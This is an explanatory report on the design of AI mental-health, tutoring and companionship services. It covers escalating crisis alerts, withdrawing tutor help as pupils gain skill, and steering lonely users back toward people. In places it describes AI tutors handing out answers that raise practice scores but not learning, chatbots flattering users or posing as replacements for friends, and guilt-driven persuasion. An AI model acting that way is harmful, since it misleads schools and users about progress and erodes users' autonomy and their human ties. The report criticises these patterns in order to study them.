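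The service should require stronger evidence for each step that involves more people. If a false alarm leads only to a text asking "Are you all right?", the user loses a minute and may even welcome the message. But if it leads to a message to a relative, the service reveals something that the user may have chosen to keep private and that may not even be true.

### Asking the police to check

A welfare check is a visit, often by the police, to someone's home to find out whether they are safe. It may save a person who can't or won't answer. It can also frighten them, reveal their situation to neighbours or a violent partner, and make them unwilling to mention suicide again.

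In the Sona study, the only person who reported current suicidal thoughts had first triggered an alert at enrolment. Clinicians could not reach them by phone, email or text. Thirty days later the questionnaire triggered another alert, and this time the person replied to texts. They disclosed suicidal thoughts and concrete plans but declined a safety assessment and a safety plan. The clinician provided crisis resources, failed to reach the emergency contact, and asked the county's mental health crisis service for a welfare check.

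The crisis service coordinated with local police, who visited the person. The person denied any intent to kill themselves, received information about local services and did not go to hospital. The county then followed up. Nobody can tell from this whether the visit averted a suicide or led a frightened person to deny what they had written. The clinician's decision was still reasonable, because it rested on a direct disclosure and came after less intrusive options had failed.

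A rule that sent police to everyone who didn't answer would be much harder to defend. With 16 alerts per 1,000 conversations and 58% of people not answering, police would make about nine visits, nearly four of them to people with no active suicidal thoughts. If only 0.1% of conversations involved such thoughts, police would make about four visits, almost all of them unnecessary. Glasner and colleagues warn that unnecessary use of emergency services can undermine trust and infringe on patients' autonomy.

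Omar should therefore ask for a visit only if he has specific evidence of imminent danger and no other way to confirm that the patient is safe. If a mental health team can visit without police, he should ask for that team first. He also needs Denise's current address, because a phone number won't show where she is. The service should confirm the address when she enrols.

### After the first contact

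By ten o'clock Omar has established that Denise has suicidal thoughts but no plan and no intention of acting on them. They write a safety plan by text, listing the signs that she is getting worse, what has helped before, and the people she can call. Her sister agrees to come over. Omar arranges a call for the next morning, when the boys will be at school, and leaves the morning clinician a record of what he decided.

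That clinician has to decide whether the 12-week course is still suitable. The system should begin its next conversation with Denise by acknowledging what happened on Tuesday. If it opens cheerfully with her sleep diary instead, she could feel that telling someone had been pointless.

Sona's follow-up questionnaire came after 30 days. In phase 2, 83 of the 133 people with a positive first screening completed it, and 38 of them still reported such thoughts. Some of the 50 who did not complete it may have recovered and lost interest, while others may have been worse.

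The acute case suggests that thirty days is too long to wait if no clinician has reached the person. Many of these people keep using the chatbot, so it could ask about their safety the next time they open it and offer to connect them with a clinician by text. Glasner and colleagues suggest studying such prompts. Continued use shouldn't be a reason to close the case, because a patient can log in every evening and still be in danger.

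## Withdrawing help as a learner gains skill

Help from an AI tutor can raise a pupil's marks without teaching the pupil much. Suppose Leo, a pupil in the invented algebra class, has to solve 3(x − 2) = 12 and doesn't know where to start. The tutor asks what would happen if he divided both sides by 3. He writes x − 2 = 4, then x = 6, and the tutor records a correct answer. Leo did the arithmetic, but the tutor chose the method, and he needed to learn how to choose it himself. After 20 such problems he could have a perfect record and still be unable to start the next one alone.

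Leo's teacher can test what he has learned by giving him a similar problem without the tutor. She should wait a few days, because he can repeat a method he saw ten minutes ago and still have forgotten it by next week. Leo will have to do algebra unaided in his exams and physics lessons, so this delayed test measures the tutor's value better than anything he does while using it.

### Scaffolding and fading

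Teachers call temporary help with a task "scaffolding". The psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the term in 1976, after studying how a tutor helped children aged three to five build a pyramid from wooden blocks. The tutor handled whatever the child could not do, so that the child could concentrate on the parts they could manage.

In algebra, fading often starts with a worked example, which is a complete solution for the pupil to study. The next example leaves out the last step, the one after that leaves out the last two, and eventually the pupil solves the whole problem alone. A beginner who has to do this too soon will mostly guess, while a pupil who already knows the method gains little from reading it again.

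Someone therefore has to judge when a pupil is ready for less help. Mastery learning raises the same problem. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) recounts Benjamin Bloom's 1968 argument that most students could reach a high standard if they mastered each unit before starting the next. The results depend heavily on how a school defines mastery.

### The school experiment in Turkey

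The best-known evidence that AI help can hide a failure to learn comes from a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani et al., 2024; journal version 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students over four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised it, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. The researchers varied only the practice, which they assigned to classes at random. Some classes had their books and notes, others also had GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and the rest had GPT Tutor. Teachers had given GPT Tutor correct solutions and common mistakes, and it was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer.

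The estimated effects in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a preprint by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, correspond to these average scores out of 100.

| Group | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students with GPT Tutor did no better in the exam than students with books, but a school that looked only at practice scores would have considered it a great success. The students' own opinions would have misled the school too, because those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam.

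The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" Bastani and colleagues concluded that the main problem was that students relied on it for answers and missed the practice they needed, rather than its errors, although it got the practice problems right only 51% of the time. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, but this doesn't solve the problem and may make copying more tempting. The exam came straight after practice, so the experiment didn't measure what students remembered a week later.

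### What later trials found

Students can learn from an ordinary chatbot if they use it to understand the material. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and randomly decided who could use AI. Those with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI right after the session, and 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) higher a week later.

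Most of the AI users asked it to explain things. The 9% who mainly had it do the work submitted better essays at first, but lost this advantage when they wrote without AI a week later. If half the students had access to AI, that 9% is only about seven people, and they chose to use it that way. The fixed time also matters, because these students had little reason to hurry, whereas a student doing homework can finish in ten minutes and stop. By contrast, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which examined millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and what they learned from them. However, this study did not randomly assign anyone to use AI.

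#### Trials lasting a term or longer

The strongest evidence of a benefit over a whole term comes from *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), by Li, Bray and colleagues. They encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own courses, mostly in applied science and mathematics. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes between spring 2025 and spring 2026. The researchers randomly chose which classes would start at once and which would wait a term, then compared each group's exam results with those from earlier years. Students took the exams without AI.

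Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations, which would put the average student with the AI tools above about 63% of students without them. The plausible range is wide, from 0.06 to 0.59. Most instructors required students to attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before they got an answer. But the average class combined three kinds of AI use, so Li and colleagues could not tell which helped. Two of the researchers, Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, had also worked on the Turkish experiment.

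*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a much smaller benefit from a two-year trial with younger pupils. The pupils attended 18 Tennessee middle schools, were behind in maths and had daily remedial sessions. Some year groups used the practice website Khan Academy with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that asks guiding questions and withholds answers. The others continued with their usual lessons and software. The pupils using Khanmigo gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, roughly what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI.

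Although 96% of pupils tried the tutor at least once, the typical pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Withholding answers stops pupils from copying them but doesn't make pupils ask for hints.

Adult encouragement may not be enough either. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) describes a trial of an AI reading tutor that most pupils wouldn't use, even though its provider recommended only 30 minutes a week. Oreopoulos and Low, who appear to be summarising the same study, report that human helpers increased use without improving achievement.

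Adjusting the difficulty of the problems may matter as much as adjusting the help. The Hechinger Report describes a five-month online course in which students whose practice problems matched their ability did better on the final exam than students who all got the same problems. The researchers equated the gain with six to nine months of schooling, but their lead developer, Angel Chung, called the conversion "not a perfect estimate". Their draft paper had not yet been peer-reviewed.

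None of these trials compared help that fades with help that stays constant. They support testing pupils without AI and making them attempt a problem before getting help. The case for fading help rests on older teaching practice and on the reasonable idea that pupils need to practise what they will have to do alone.

### Keeping a human tutor in the conversation

AI can also help a human tutor teach better. Tutor CoPilot suggests replies that the tutor can use, edit or ignore, and pupils never talk to it. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024, *Tutor CoPilot*) randomly gave it to about half of 783 online maths tutors, who taught 1,013 pupils aged roughly 8 to 12 over two months. Pupils passed the short test at the end of a lesson in 66% of sessions with tutors who had the tool and 62% of sessions with tutors who didn't. For low-rated tutors, the figures were 65% and 56%. Tutors with the tool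 asked pupils for explanations more often and gave less generic praise. The tool cost about $20 a year per tutor.

End-of-year test scores did not improve significantly. This isn't surprising, because the trial was short and pupils kept switching between tutors who had the tool and tutors who didn't. The end-of-lesson tests don't show how much the pupils remembered later.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM Team and the education company Eedi, reports a trial that reversed the roles, with AI writing the messages and humans checking them. The trial ran for seven weeks with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform gave either a prewritten hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a human working alone or LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, supervised by one of 17 qualified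 teachers.

The supervisors sent 76.4% of LearnLM's drafts with almost no changes. Pupils then answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time after a LearnLM session, 60.7% after a session with a human alone and 56.2% after a hint. The difference between LearnLM and the human tutors could plausibly be from 1.4 points in the humans' favour to 12.4 in LearnLM's. A later review found five factual errors among 3,617 drafts, but it apparently covered only drafts the supervisors had changed, so it could have missed errors in those they approved unchanged.

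The tutors' edits are useful evidence for designing a fading schedule. About 44% of the edits changed the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had understood. One tutor described the typical reaction as "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing." Too much help can annoy a capable pupil as well as waste time. The trial can't show how LearnLM would have performed unsupervised or over a whole year. Eedi's *Launched* announced a second trial with a standardised assessment, with results expected in summer 2026.

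Where a school can't get any human tutors, AI may be a fair substitute. *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants. But it counted differences of up to 0.25 standard deviations as equivalent, a margin about three times Khanmigo's yearly effect.

### England's product safety standards

England's Department for Education has turned some of these lessons into guidance for companies that supply schools. Under its *Generative AI* (2026), updated on 19 January, developers should prevent "cognitive deskilling". By default, products should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. They should start with hints or partial steps, ask the pupil to try something, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. They should also report to teachers when pupils get the system to do their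 thinking, for example by pasting in text or clicking a "complete this for me" button.

The education secretary explained in a speech published by the Department for Education that pupils learn when they make a genuine effort before receiving help. The results from Turkey are consistent with this, although the GPT Tutor results also show that withholding the answer doesn't guarantee that pupils learn more.

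The standards on emotional and social development are stricter than most of the laws described earlier. Products should avoid phrases such as "I think" and shouldn't use characters that suggest a person unless a time-limited task, such as a language role play, requires it. The cartoon owl that teaches fractions would therefore be hard to justify. Products should not flatter pupils, invite them to talk about their feelings or change their replies when a pupil tries to leave. They should remind pupils to ask a classmate or teacher, and enforce time limits that only staff can lift, after recording a reason.

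Products should also tell teachers how emotionally involved each pupil has become, without revealing what the pupil wrote, and notify the school's safeguarding lead of worrying patterns. This protects some of the pupil's privacy, but a teacher who sees only "high emotional engagement" may not know whether the pupil is lonely or had one bad afternoon. Developers still have to interpret much of this. The University of Oxford is preparing an online guide with the department, and its *Call for Submissions* invites developers to contribute imagined examples.

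### A fading schedule for the algebra tutor

The algebra tutor could offer five levels of help. The numbers are illustrative, and a pupil could be at different levels for different skills.

| Level | What the tutor does | What the pupil does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Waits for an attempt at the first step, then shows a solved example line by line | Explains one line and solves a similar problem |
| 3 | Shows a solution with some steps missing | Fills in the steps |
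| 2 | Offers a hint after a wrong attempt | Solves the whole problem |
| 1 | Marks the finished answer right or wrong | Finds and corrects any mistake |
| 0 | Gives no help | Works alone |

Level 4 needs some care in England because the standards advise against giving complete worked examples by default. Having the learner attempt the first step and then revealing the example gradually is meant to meet those standards. The teacher could also present the first example on the board.

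Every Monday, the class takes a ten-question test on paper, without the tutor, on the skill they practised the week before. They finish practising on Thursday, so they can't rely on something they saw that morning. A pupil who scores 8 or more moves down one level of help, one who scores 5 to 7 stays at the same level for another week, and one who scores 4 or less moves up a level. If Leo starts at level 4 and scores 8, 9, 6, 8 and 9, he works without help from the sixth week. He takes another test a month later and returns to level 1 if he scores below 8.

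#### A threshold that is too low or too high

The pass mark has to separate pupils who have learned the skill from those who were lucky. Suppose Leo now gets 90% of such questions right without help, while his classmate Hana gets 50%. If each answer is independent of the others, their chances of moving to less help are as follows:

| Pass mark out of 10 | Leo moves on | Hana moves on |
|---|---|---|
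| 6 | Over 99% | 38% |
| 8 | 93% | 5% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.1% |

With a pass mark of 6, Hana has a 76% chance of passing at least one of three weekly tests. She could soon be working alone on equations she can't solve, and she might blame her own ability in maths instead of the schedule. With a pass mark of 10, Leo would take about 11 weeks on average to get from level 4 to level 0, compared with just over four weeks with a pass mark of 8. For most of those 11 weeks, the tutor would be giving him hints he didn't need.

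A mark of 8 is a reasonable compromise, but it will still misjudge some pupils. A pupil who gets 70% of questions right would pass 38% of the time. Real questions also aren't independent, since a pupil who always loses the minus sign will get every question with a minus sign wrong. The teacher should look at the mistakes as well as the total.

Many programs instead use a run of correct answers, which is easier to achieve by luck. Hana has a 51% chance of getting three in a row right within ten questions and a 79% chance within twenty. Oreopoulos and colleagues tested such a rule with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils. Requiring three correct answers in a row increased the share of pupils who got three in a row by 28.7 percentage points, but the requirement alone did not clearly improve scores on a test a week later. Pupils answered 4.62 more questions on average but got only 1.23 more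 right.

The rule looked more promising alongside an AI tutor that guided pupils through their mistakes. On the delayed test's question about the first exercise they had practised, pupils with both the rule and the tutor scored about three percentage points higher than pupils with the rule but no AI, though the difference was only marginally significant. The two groups scored almost the same on the equivalent question from a topic they hadn't practised. The algebra tutor should therefore test a pupil after a good run in practice, and reduce its help only once the pupil has passed.

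#### When a pupil is stuck

A pupil can stay at level 2 and ask for hints until there is nothing left to work out. The tutor could stop after two genuine attempts and two hints without progress, or after ten minutes on one problem. It might then say, "Ask a classmate or Ms Okafor about this one. Your brackets are right, and the mistake comes when you move the 6." The pupil then doesn't have to explain the whole problem again.

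In class, the pupil asks a willing classmate who has passed that skill, then the teacher if still stuck. The teacher should vary the helpers so that the same pupil doesn't spend every lesson teaching. At home, the tutor saves the problem for the next lesson and offers a different one. A pupil at level 0 can also ask for a hint on a single problem, and the program records the request for the teacher to see.

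Since many of the pupils in Tennessee didn't ask for help after mistakes, the algebra tutor should offer it at levels 2 to 4. A pupil who never uses the tutor may be independent or may have given up, and Monday's test will help the teacher tell which.

### What the teacher sees and decides

The program can propose a change of level, but the teacher should be able to overrule it. If Leo scores 3 the day after his grandfather's funeral, he doesn't need to go back to simpler problems. The teacher needs little information to make these decisions.

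| What the teacher sees | What she may decide |
|---|---|
| Unaided test scores, separate from practice scores | Change a pupil's level or give another test |
| The step at which several pupils got stuck | Teach that step again to the class |
| Requests for complete answers | Ask the pupil to talk through a problem |
| Time spent with the tutor | Keep or extend the limit |
| Date of her last conversation with each pupil | Choose whom to speak to next |

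Records of pupils' conversations with the tutor can help the teacher plan lessons. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, a conceptual paper on primary maths, recommends reading them to judge the quality of pupils' thinking. Four of the 25 instructors in the university trial said they had used chat logs to find out what students didn't understand. A school in New York would have to check how far the state's new limits on minors' data allow the tutor to reuse such records.

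A dashboard can also give the teacher an excuse not to talk to pupils. If she speaks only to those it marks in red, a quiet girl who scores 7 every week may go a term without a conversation. Ms Okafor could instead speak to six pupils a week for three minutes each, which takes 18 minutes and reaches all 30 every five weeks. She should ask each pupil to solve a problem aloud before she opens the record, so that the scores don't influence what she notices.

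About a quarter of the instructors in the university trial noticed changes in how students sought human help. One got fewer emails about course arrangements and fewer office-hour visits. This saves the instructor time if students only had questions about deadlines, but it is less helpful if they would have gone on to say that they were completely lost.

Teachers can also rely too heavily on AI. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a draft paper, "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching", on a study of 193 teachers in Turkey. Sungu, one of the researchers, thinks some teachers may have used AI to generate lesson notes and homework with very little input of their own. Ms Okafor would make a similar mistake if she let the tutor write a pupil's school report from the dashboard.

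### Pupils who need permanent help

A schedule for withdrawing help would be unfair to a blind pupil if it included his screen reader. He needs it to read the equation, so taking it away would test his eyesight. The weekly test should therefore withhold help only with the skill the class is learning. A pupil who can't write quickly keeps extra time, and one with dyscalculia, a lasting difficulty with numbers, may keep a calculator while learning to rearrange equations.

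The harder case is a pupil who needs help with the algebra itself. Suppose Maya has a memory impairment and loses track of the steps without a list in front of her. She may always need the list. Under the ordinary rule, she would fail every Monday and seem to have learned nothing. The teacher could instead keep her at level 3 for as long as necessary and measure whether she solves harder problems with the same list.

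It would also be unfair to assume too early that a disabled pupil can't manage with less help. Maya, her parents and the school's special needs coordinator could agree to remove one item from the list for two weeks and put it back if her scores fall. They should try again only when they have reason to expect a different result, because failing every year would teach her nothing useful.

The English standards don't fully settle this. Under them, developers should state which special educational needs a product suits, and the standards also mention the legal duty not to discriminate. But they allow exceptions to the limits on full solutions only in specific cases, and their only example is a review of earlier material. A developer who read this strictly might lock the worked examples that Maya needs. Her teacher should be able to unlock them permanently, without justifying it again each week.

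## Returning the user to other people

Most students eventually learn to solve equations without an AI tutor, but a user who relies on an AI system for company can't learn to provide that company themselves. If the system has taken over part of their social life, cutting back its help leaves a gap they may not know how to fill.

Suppose Graham, a 54-year-old patient in the 12-week depression service, stopped going to a weekly quiz with his friend Neil after losing his job in January. By week 3 he is telling the system most of what he used to tell Neil. He isn't in danger, so the crisis procedures don't apply, and no one will phone him unless his scores get worse. The service could help him in six ways, listed roughly in order of how much support they give, not by their results.

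| Method | What the system does | What Graham does | How staff know it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| General suggestion | Mentions that seeing friends may help | Everything else | They don't, unless someone asks him |
| Specific plan | Helps him choose a person, a time and an opening line | Makes contact at that time | He answers one question the next day |
| Rehearsal | Plays the other person, then stops | Practises, then has the real conversation | He reports whether the conversation took place |
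| Everyday questions | Answers, and mentions someone who may know more | Asks that person | He answers a monthly question about whom he has asked for help |
| Warm handoff | Drafts a short introduction for staff to pass on | Approves it and goes to the first meeting | The group or clinician confirms, with his permission, that he came |
| Joint session | Prepares a topic and stays in the background | Invites a relative, friend or therapist | Both people confirm that they met |

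### From a suggestion to a plan

A general suggestion to seek out other people is easy to give and easy to test for. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable patterns in AI conversations, checks replies to users who seem lonely, withdrawn or in conflict with their families. It flags an assistant that fails to encourage human connection, for example by presenting itself as a replacement or approving of the user's withdrawal, unless the user explicitly asked for a replacement.

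This check could catch a system that tells Graham he is better off without Neil, but it can't show whether Graham ever contacts Neil. A system might pass every time with a stock sentence about the value of friends. Graham probably already knows that seeing Neil would do him good, so he wouldn't learn anything from it.

The system helps Graham make a specific plan by asking whom he would like to see, when he could get in touch and how he would begin. He decides to text Neil on Wednesday, after washing up: "Are you going to the quiz tomorrow?" Psychologists use the term "implementation intention" for a plan that ties an action to a particular moment. Much of the research on these plans concerns goals such as exercise, with no AI involved. This research supports the method but doesn't show that a chatbot can use it to revive a friendship.

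On Thursday the system asks once whether he sent the text. If he didn't, it asks what got in the way, because the next step depends on the reason. If he can't afford an evening out, he could suggest a walk instead. If he is ashamed of losing his job, he may expect Neil to think less of him.

People can overestimate how harshly others will judge them. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, cite survey findings that 7% of US college students would judge a peer for seeking mental health help, while 41% believe that others would judge them. These findings are about students seeking human help and can't predict how Neil will react, but they suggest that the system has reason to ask about Graham's fear before accepting it as fact.

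### A trial of social prompts

Cachia and colleagues also tested Flourish, an app that encourages people to take such steps. They enrolled 486 undergraduates, most of them women, at Chapman University, the University of Washington and Foothill College in autumn 2024. They randomly assigned each student either to use the app for six weeks or to wait. They told students with the app to try to use it at least two days a week, and both groups received course or research credit.

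Flourish's chatbot, Sunnie, asked students how they felt, talked with them and recommended short activities. Some activities, such as journalling and breathing exercises, were solitary. Others involved complimenting someone, expressing gratitude or having a meaningful conversation.

Loneliness fell in both groups during the term, and slightly faster among students with the app. The difference grew by about 0.05 points on the loneliness scale between surveys, or 0.15 points over the six weeks, a very small effect. Students with the app also felt a slightly stronger sense of belonging on campus. By week six, their positive feelings were 0.33 standard deviations higher than the waiting group's. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

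The trial did not establish that students spent more time with other people. Its listed measures cover feelings of loneliness, belonging and closeness to the university, but not how often students met or talked with others. Cachia and colleagues suspect that real-world actions such as expressing gratitude contributed to the results. This is plausible, but students could also have felt less lonely because they enjoyed talking to Sunnie. A weekly count of conversations with friends would have helped separate these explanations.

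Because the comparison was with a waiting list, attention or expectation could also explain some of the effect. Two of the researchers work for the company behind Flourish and sit on its board, and another advises it and owns shares. The students reported their own use, and the figures are hard to reconcile. The headline average is 3.49 days a week, but the averages for the three two-week periods add up to about 16 days, or 2.6 a week. Only 43% of students met the two-day minimum throughout.

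### Rehearsal and everyday questions

Graham owes Neil $200 and hasn't texted him because he would rather avoid him than mention it. The system could play Neil so that Graham can practise the conversation. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, argue that AI companions should serve as bridges to human relationships, and propose role-play that has firm limits and is clearly labelled as fiction. They cite early evidence that people can practise conversations with a chatbot, gain confidence and use the skills in real life. They present their own prototypes as a starting point for discussion, so these add no evidence about whether users go on to have the real conversation.

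The system has only Graham's description of Neil, and an agreeable model may play a Neil who forgives everything at once. Practising with a relieved Neil and then an annoyed one would prepare Graham better. After that, he has little more to learn from the software.

Some users will rehearse a conversation repeatedly and never have it, because practice reduces their anxiety without exposing them to any risk. After two attempts, the system could say, "You have a clear opening line, and more practice probably won't improve it. Would you like to send it tonight, send something shorter, or leave it for now?" Staff can also compare how many conversations patients rehearse with how many they report having. If 100 patients rehearse a conversation and only 20 have it, the method needs review, although some of the other 80 may have sensibly decided against it.

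Everyday questions are an easier way for Graham to return to other people because he doesn't have to discuss his feelings. If he asks the system why his bicycle chain keeps slipping, it could explain how to check for wear and add that Neil, who repairs bikes, might be able to look at it. The depression service deletes details about other people after each conversation, so Graham would first have to make a short list of people he is happy to ask and what they know about.

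The system should still answer the question, because Graham could get the answer from another chatbot in seconds if it refused. It should leave out the suggestion when a question is urgent or embarrassing, and otherwise make it perhaps once a week, so that asking about a bicycle doesn't become another exercise. The evidence for this method is indirect. In the abstention trial by Zhao and colleagues, 18.8% of the written responses from people who gave up AI for two weeks described seeking more interaction with others, but the trial removed AI altogether and did not test redirecting questions.

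### Introducing the next helper

An ordinary referral gives the user a name and a phone number and leaves them to make contact, which many may not do. HealthDay's *Digital therapy app improves mental health of college students* reports a trial in which students received either a referral or immediate access to a therapy app with guided self-help after a mental health screening. Within six months, 30.2% of the referred students had used services, compared with 74.4% of those offered the app. The odds of using services were 6.7 times as high in the app group at six months, but only 1.8 times as high at two years.

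Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the senior author, said in WashU's *Study finds digital therapy app improves student mental health* (2026) that many students approach a counselling centre only once they reach a crisis. The trial supports giving people something they can start straight away, but it offered them an app, so it can't show how well a personal introduction works.

#### A warm handoff to a community group

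Social prescribing uses such introductions. A doctor or nurse refers a patient to a non-medical activity or source of help, such as a choir, a gardening project or debt advice. A link worker often finds out first what the patient cares about, and may go with them to the first meeting. Any evidence from these services is about introductions made by people. A chatbot that sends Graham a list of local groups leaves out most of what the link worker does, so its provider shouldn't claim the same benefits.

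The system could draft a note introducing Graham to a Tuesday walking group: "Graham is 54 and used to enjoy walking. He'd rather not talk about work at first." The note doesn't mention depression, and he can change or withdraw it. Maria, the clinic nurse, then phones Joyce, who runs the group, with Graham on the line. Joyce agrees to meet him in the car park ten minutes before the walk. Maria checks the next day whether he went, and again a month later. If the next helper is a clinician, Maria also has to confirm that they have read the note.

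The provider should count the people who keep attending. Suppose 100 patients agree to a handoff in a year, staff introduce 80 of them, 55 attend once and 35 are still attending a month later. A report of "100 referrals" would omit the fact that 65 of those people never attended or had stopped within a month. At 20 minutes each, the 80 introductions would take about 27 hours of staff time.

A handoff can also put someone on a waiting list. If the walking group is full, loses three members a month and receives five new referrals a month, its queue grows by two people a month. After six months, 12 people are waiting, and the last of them can expect to wait four months. Being turned away could confirm Graham's belief that nobody wants him there. Maria should check for a vacancy before the system mentions the group, and stop sending people when the queue gets too long. If Graham still wants to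 wait, he needs to know how long the wait is likely to be and what help he will have until then.

#### A therapy app in Mexico

AI support may lead people to human help even when its referral feature fails. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports a trial in which half of 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild distress received free access to an app called Mindsurf. The app combined a mood diary and guided exercises with an AI chatbot that used techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. Over six months, the women with access were 35% more likely than the others to report attending psychotherapy in the previous month, a difference of about five percentage points.

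Only four women contacted a therapist through the app, so the built-in referral can't explain the increase. Angelucci and colleagues think the app made symptoms more manageable, which could have made it easier to arrange therapy or benefit from it. The increase was concentrated among women with moderate or severe distress at the start.

The women with access also felt about 0.2 standard deviations less isolated and went out for leisure on more days. The survey had no question about whether they went with anyone. As in the Flourish trial, greater contact with friends and relatives is a reasonable guess, but it wasn't measured.

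#### Joint sessions

In a joint session, the service includes another person in the user's support. Graham might invite his sister to a 30-minute call after preparing one question with the system: "What would make this month easier?" The system displays the question and stays silent unless one of them asks for help. He could go through his sleep diary with a therapist in the same way. He should choose in advance what the other person may see, and be able to cancel without explaining why.

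Therapists have long held sessions with couples and families, but their results depend partly on having a trained person in the room. Flourish Science's *Study of Student Flourishing*, a trial still listed as enrolling, directly tests adding a friend to an AI service. Flourish Science plans to enroll 2,500 students and compare those who use Flourish alone, those who use it with a friend or relative as a "buddy", and those who rely on existing resources. The main outcomes are well-being, loneliness and belonging, so even a good result might not show whether students and their buddies saw more of each other.

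### Judging a service by the user's relationships

All six methods assume that a service should be designed around more than its own relationship with the user. *Relationship-Centered Care* (Shukla, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases a design model on this assumption. It argues that developers of mental health systems concentrate too much on the bond between patient and AI, which can offer only the appearance of connection. It proposes judging a system by its effect on the patient's whole network of relationships, including those with therapists, relatives and peers.

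If a product aimed to return users to other people, its developers would market it as a bridge to human care. Instead of the current prompt to share their feelings, users might see an offer to help draft a message to someone they trust. A patient could complete a thought record, an exercise for examining a distressing thought, with a trusted person. Developers would measure the quality and frequency of supportive human contact as the main behavioural outcome, ahead of how faithfully patients follow the program, though reducing symptoms would remain a legitimate aim.

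Shukla and colleagues have not yet tested the model, and its main measure, a count of conversations, could mislead a provider. Suppose one patient's PHQ-9 score falls from 14 to 7 while she continues to see one close friend each week. Another patient's score stays at 13 while his weekly conversations rise from two to four. The count would favour his result, although she may have all the company she wants. A provider needs to measure both symptoms and contact, and to ask patients whether the contact was welcome.

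#### When the family is harmful

Aisha, for example, is a 23-year-old patient whose parents threatened her when she left home. If the system suggests that she contact her family, it is sending her back to the people she escaped from. If it measures progress by counting calls, it will record an improvement when she answers her mother and a setback when she blocks her mother's number.

The proposal specifies *supportive* contact, which would exclude these calls, but software can't tell from a call log whether a conversation was supportive. So a clinician should ask Aisha at the start whom the system may suggest and whom it should never suggest, and ask again every few weeks, as with trusted contacts. The system also shouldn't assume that a rehearsed conversation should end in reconciliation, since a successful one for Aisha might be one in which she tells her mother not to call again.

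#### When there is nobody to return to

Shukla and colleagues make an exception for people in acute crisis or with no access to human support, because steering them away from the AI could do harm. This exception may cover many of the people who use AI for company. In *Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use*, Wang-Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,090 people in China and sorted them into five groups by the kinds of support they got from AI. The largest group, 378 people, relied on it most for emotional support and companionship. They reported the least support in real life, with an average score of 1.76, compared with 3.58 in the group that got the least support from AI.

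The survey can't establish whether using AI led to this lack of support. The same 378 people scored lowest on needing human support and on seeking it. If those answers are accurate, prompts to find company may be unwelcome to the people who have the least of it. But the group scored lowest on every real-life measure, so part of the difference could come from how its members answer questionnaires.

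Loneliness can also have causes that conversation can't remove. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) lists stigma, geographic isolation, unpredictable work schedules and disability. A cleaner who works nights can't join a walking group on Tuesday mornings, however good her plan is. She may need a group that meets in the afternoon or online, or a lift to get there.

A service should not require a user to give up the chatbot before it helps her reconnect with other people. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), 14 of 15 Replika users described particular gaps that their human relationships didn't reliably fill, and they generally saw the chatbot as a supplement to those relationships. For someone with no friends or family, the first regular human contact might be a volunteer visitor or a nurse who phones every Friday. If the area has neither, the provider should continue the support and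 report the shortage to the commissioner, instead of recording the patient as a failure.

### Phoning a friend

An 82-year-old woman mentions to her home companion device that she hasn't spoken to her friend Ruth since Christmas. The device asks whether she would like to ring Ruth. "Oh, she won't want to hear from me," the woman says.

The device asks, "Is there something that makes it hard to ring?" She says she forgot Ruth's birthday, and she can't hear Ruth properly on the phone anyway.

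"Would a late card be easier than a call?" She says it might, because she has some cards in a drawer. The device then mentions that her daughter will phone on Sunday and offers to remind her to ask about the volume. "Yes, do that," she says, "but don't go on about Ruth."

"I won't bring her up again unless you do," the device replies. "Would you like the radio on?"

The device asks about the obstacle once, and her answer reveals two practical problems that a general remark about friendship would have missed. It offers a smaller step and asks permission before setting a reminder. It stores only the reminder and deletes it after Sunday, because she wants it to forget most of what she says. It doesn't claim to be worried about her or tell her that Ruth must be lonely, since either would use guilt to get her to the phone. The question about the volume also gives her daughter something useful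 to do.

If the woman never writes the card, the device leaves the matter alone. Unlike a patient who refuses crisis help, she is in no danger, so she can refuse for good. She may have reasons for avoiding Ruth that she doesn't want to tell a machine.

The timing of a suggestion affects how the user interprets it. If the woman has just said that she misses her late husband, "Have you thought of ringing Ruth?" could sound as if the device wants to end the conversation. The device should first respond to what she said about him. If Ruth knew him, it could later ask the woman whether she would enjoy talking about him with Ruth.

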